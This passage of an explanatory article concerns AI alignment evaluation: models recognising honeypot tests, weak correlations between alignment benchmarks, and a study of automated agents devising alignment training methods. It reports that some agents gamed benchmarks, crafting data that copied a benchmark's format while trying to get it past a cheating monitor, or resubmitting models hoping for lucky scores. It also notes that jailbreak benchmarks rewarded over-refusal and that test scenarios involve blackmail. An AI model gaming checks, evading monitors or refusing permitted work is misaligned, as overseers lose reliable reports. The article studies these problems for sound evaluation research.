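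It isn't clear how much the honeypot-like training contributed to the models' awareness of being tested. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues wrote that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models that had trained on those dilemmas, yet awareness is also high in later models. Greater general ability, published descriptions of tests and the many simulated tasks in reinforcement learning are plausible causes. To isolate the effect of the dilemmas, a developer could train two copies of a model, one with them and one without, and compare how often each recognises unrelated tests.

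### What one alignment test predicts about another

A developer who distrusts one test might turn to others, but good results on one alignment test say little about the next. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 alignment tests. For each pair of tests, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

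Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s ranks on the two tests. A value of 1 means both tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The average was 0.107. At that value, a model that beats another on the first test has roughly a 54% chance of beating it on the second, compared with 50% if the orders were unrelated.

The link is weak but probably real. When the researchers shuffled the scores 10,000 times, the average correlation stayed between −0.019 and 0.029 in 95% of the shuffles. They also combined all but one of the tests into a common factor and used it to predict the models' ranking on the remaining test. The average correlation was 0.288, or 0.165 after they controlled for general capability.

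A test's subject also doesn't reliably show what the test predicts. Two tests of whether a model recognises missing information or unanswerable questions agreed strongly, but two tests of reward hacking, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, did not.

More tests help considerably. If every pair of tests had the same correlation $\rho$, the average score on $k$ tests would correlate with the average score on $k$ different tests at

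$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.107$, this comes to 0.26 for three tests and 0.80 for 33. Three honeypots are therefore a poor basis for judging a model's general conduct, and a large, varied collection is much better.

The true correlation may be somewhat higher than 0.107, because random error in the tests lowers the measured figure, and so does comparing similar models. All 13 models came from one company. The figure also describes differences between finished models, so it doesn't limit how training can change the scores. OpenAI's trait training raised most test scores at once, while training on scenarios that resemble one test can raise that score and leave the others unchanged.

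### Automated researchers and their benchmarks

A large experiment from August 2026 shows how much the choice of tests matters. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods for ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They could try a new method about every half hour. A monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model.

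The agents tried to raise a score based on three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark $b$, the score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes:

$$\mathrm{closed}(b)=\frac{\mathrm{score}_b-\mathrm{baseline}_b}{1-\mathrm{baseline}_b}.$$

A model that improves from 60% to 90% closes 75% of the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

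Chen and colleagues then checked these gains in three ways. For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Finally, they did better in almost every comparison using Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios, talks to the model being tested and passes the transcript to a judge.

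The Petri audit is the strongest check. Some hidden benchmarks closely resembled the visible ones. For power-seeking, both used text-adventure games from the same collection. The researchers also used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit, which can inflate the winner's score. If 150 equally good methods were each measured with a typical random error of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. The researchers didn't use the main study's Petri results to choose anything.

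The study also repeated the search with a single benchmark as the target. For prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in the material it reads, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the target benchmark. On two benchmarks it had not been optimised for, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. For jailbreaks, three teams each raised their own benchmark's score, but the average change on the tests they hadn't seen was close to zero. The jailbreak benchmarks also favoured refusing everything. On one of them, methods that failed a check for over-refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed.

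Higher benchmark scores also stopped leading to clearly better audit results. The table shows Petri scores, from 1 (best) to 10, for methods at different positions in the agents' rankings.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

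A mid-ranked method did about as well as the top-ranked one. The researchers compared only four methods for each of two failures, so they can't tell whether the gains really level off. But the results are what one would expect if the later improvements came partly from fitting the benchmarks.

The monitors flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating. In ten of these, the agent had deliberately created training data that copied a benchmark's format, while trying to get it past the monitor. None of those ten reached the top three in its ranking. The more common form of cheating was to resubmit the same model in case it scored higher by chance.

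The study leaves out failures that are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. It also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, or whether the models behave better in real use. The samples used to check capabilities were small enough that all ten methods passed, even though scores for following precise instructions fell in every case, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

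In the early study on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, the agent optimised the Petri score directly. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri was a fair test in the main experiment, but here it was the target, so the 65% is weaker evidence of good behaviour in other settings.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that automated alignment research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work. The concern is about tasks that are hard to supervise. Chen and colleagues chose failures with ready-made measurements, so their success doesn't answer that concern.

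### Ways to keep a test fair

The simplest remedy is to keep some kinds of scenario well away from training. Anthropic did this with its honeypots after Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so Opus 4.5's score of 0% is more informative than Sonnet 4.5's near-zero rate. When developers discover a new failure, they can group examples of it by kind of situation, train on some groups and test on the rest. They then have to judge how different the training and test situations are. If both involve a threatened shutdown and a convenient secret, a good test result tells developers little about how the model responds to other temptations. Scenarios very unlike the training examples may look so odd that the model recognises them as tests.

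Randomised scenarios make a test harder to memorise. A program can vary the company, temptation, tools and consequences on each run. But if only the names and industry change, the plot stays recognisable, as the Haiku 4.5 suite showed, so the program also has to vary the decision. It can still only vary features that somebody thought to include.

Automated audits go further because the auditing model can invent new situations and adapt to the responses. Anthropic also filters its audits for realism. But the auditor may overlook the same things as the model it tests. In the main study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the audits and judged them, so a blind spot in that model could affect both the scenarios and the scores. Audits also stop being independent once developers use them to choose between training methods.

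Tests built from real use are the least likely to seem staged. Jagadeesh and colleagues used them to check whether their trait-trained model had merely become better at recognising tests. The model still did better on most of them, so test recognition is less likely to explain the whole gain. However, the model improved less on these tests than on the others. Evaluation awareness could explain some of that difference, but so could the greater difficulty of the other tests, which left more room to improve.

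Ordinary use also contains few opportunities for blackmail or sabotage. A sample of 3,000 conversations can give a useful upper bound on how often common failures occur, but it may include no cases in which the model could do serious harm. Developers still need invented scenarios for such cases, even though these scenarios have problems with realism.

None of these remedies helps with situations that nobody thinks to test, such as those in the 2026 hacking incidents. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". If its expanded alignment environments come to resemble the replications it now uses as tests, a good score on the replications will be as hard to interpret as Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate.
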